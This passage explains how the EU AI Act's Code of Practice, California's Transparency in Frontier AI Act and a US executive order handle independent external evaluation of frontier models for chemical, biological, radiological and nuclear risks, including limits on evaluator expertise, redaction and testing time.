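The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to document the tests. It doesn't require outsiders to run the tests. But developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test a model for serious risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

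The code asks evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk they are assessing as well as skill in testing models, so a team of good programmers without a biologist should not be enough for a biological evaluation. The exception for developers who search for qualified evaluators and find none could matter a great deal in this field, because few people know both weapons and language models, and some of them can't share what they know. The developer's full report goes to the EU's AI Office, where officials need the right expertise to understand the evidence in it. The public may see only a summary without the sensitive parts.

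California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and their reports on new models must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that it used none. Developers may remove information from published documents for reasons such as public safety, national security or trade secrets. They must describe the reasons for the cuts, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full text for five years.

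The California law also makes the baseline a legal question. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, but excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from another source. A developer accused of ignoring a danger could therefore argue that its chatbot's instructions were already public, as Google did about its Gemini chats. An expert would have to decide whether scattered facts in 20 papers are "substantially similar" to one organised plan. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks when they report dangers, but an outside consultant like Relman would probably not qualify.

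Anthropic says it engages outside evaluators under the framework it uses to comply with both sets of rules, but the LessWrong reviewers found no disclosed outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks. Evaluators who only take part in a test have a weaker role than those who decide what the result means, and a law that addresses only whether outsiders were involved won't distinguish between the two.

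The US federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in mid-2026 to let the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Federal agencies could bring in cleared specialists and compare the models' answers with classified information, which no private evaluator can do. But a month is short for this work, as NNSA spent a year testing Claude before starting to design a classifier with Anthropic. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had only a week to test Claude Opus 4.6 on biology, and Anthropic's card describes what the centre examined without giving its conclusion.
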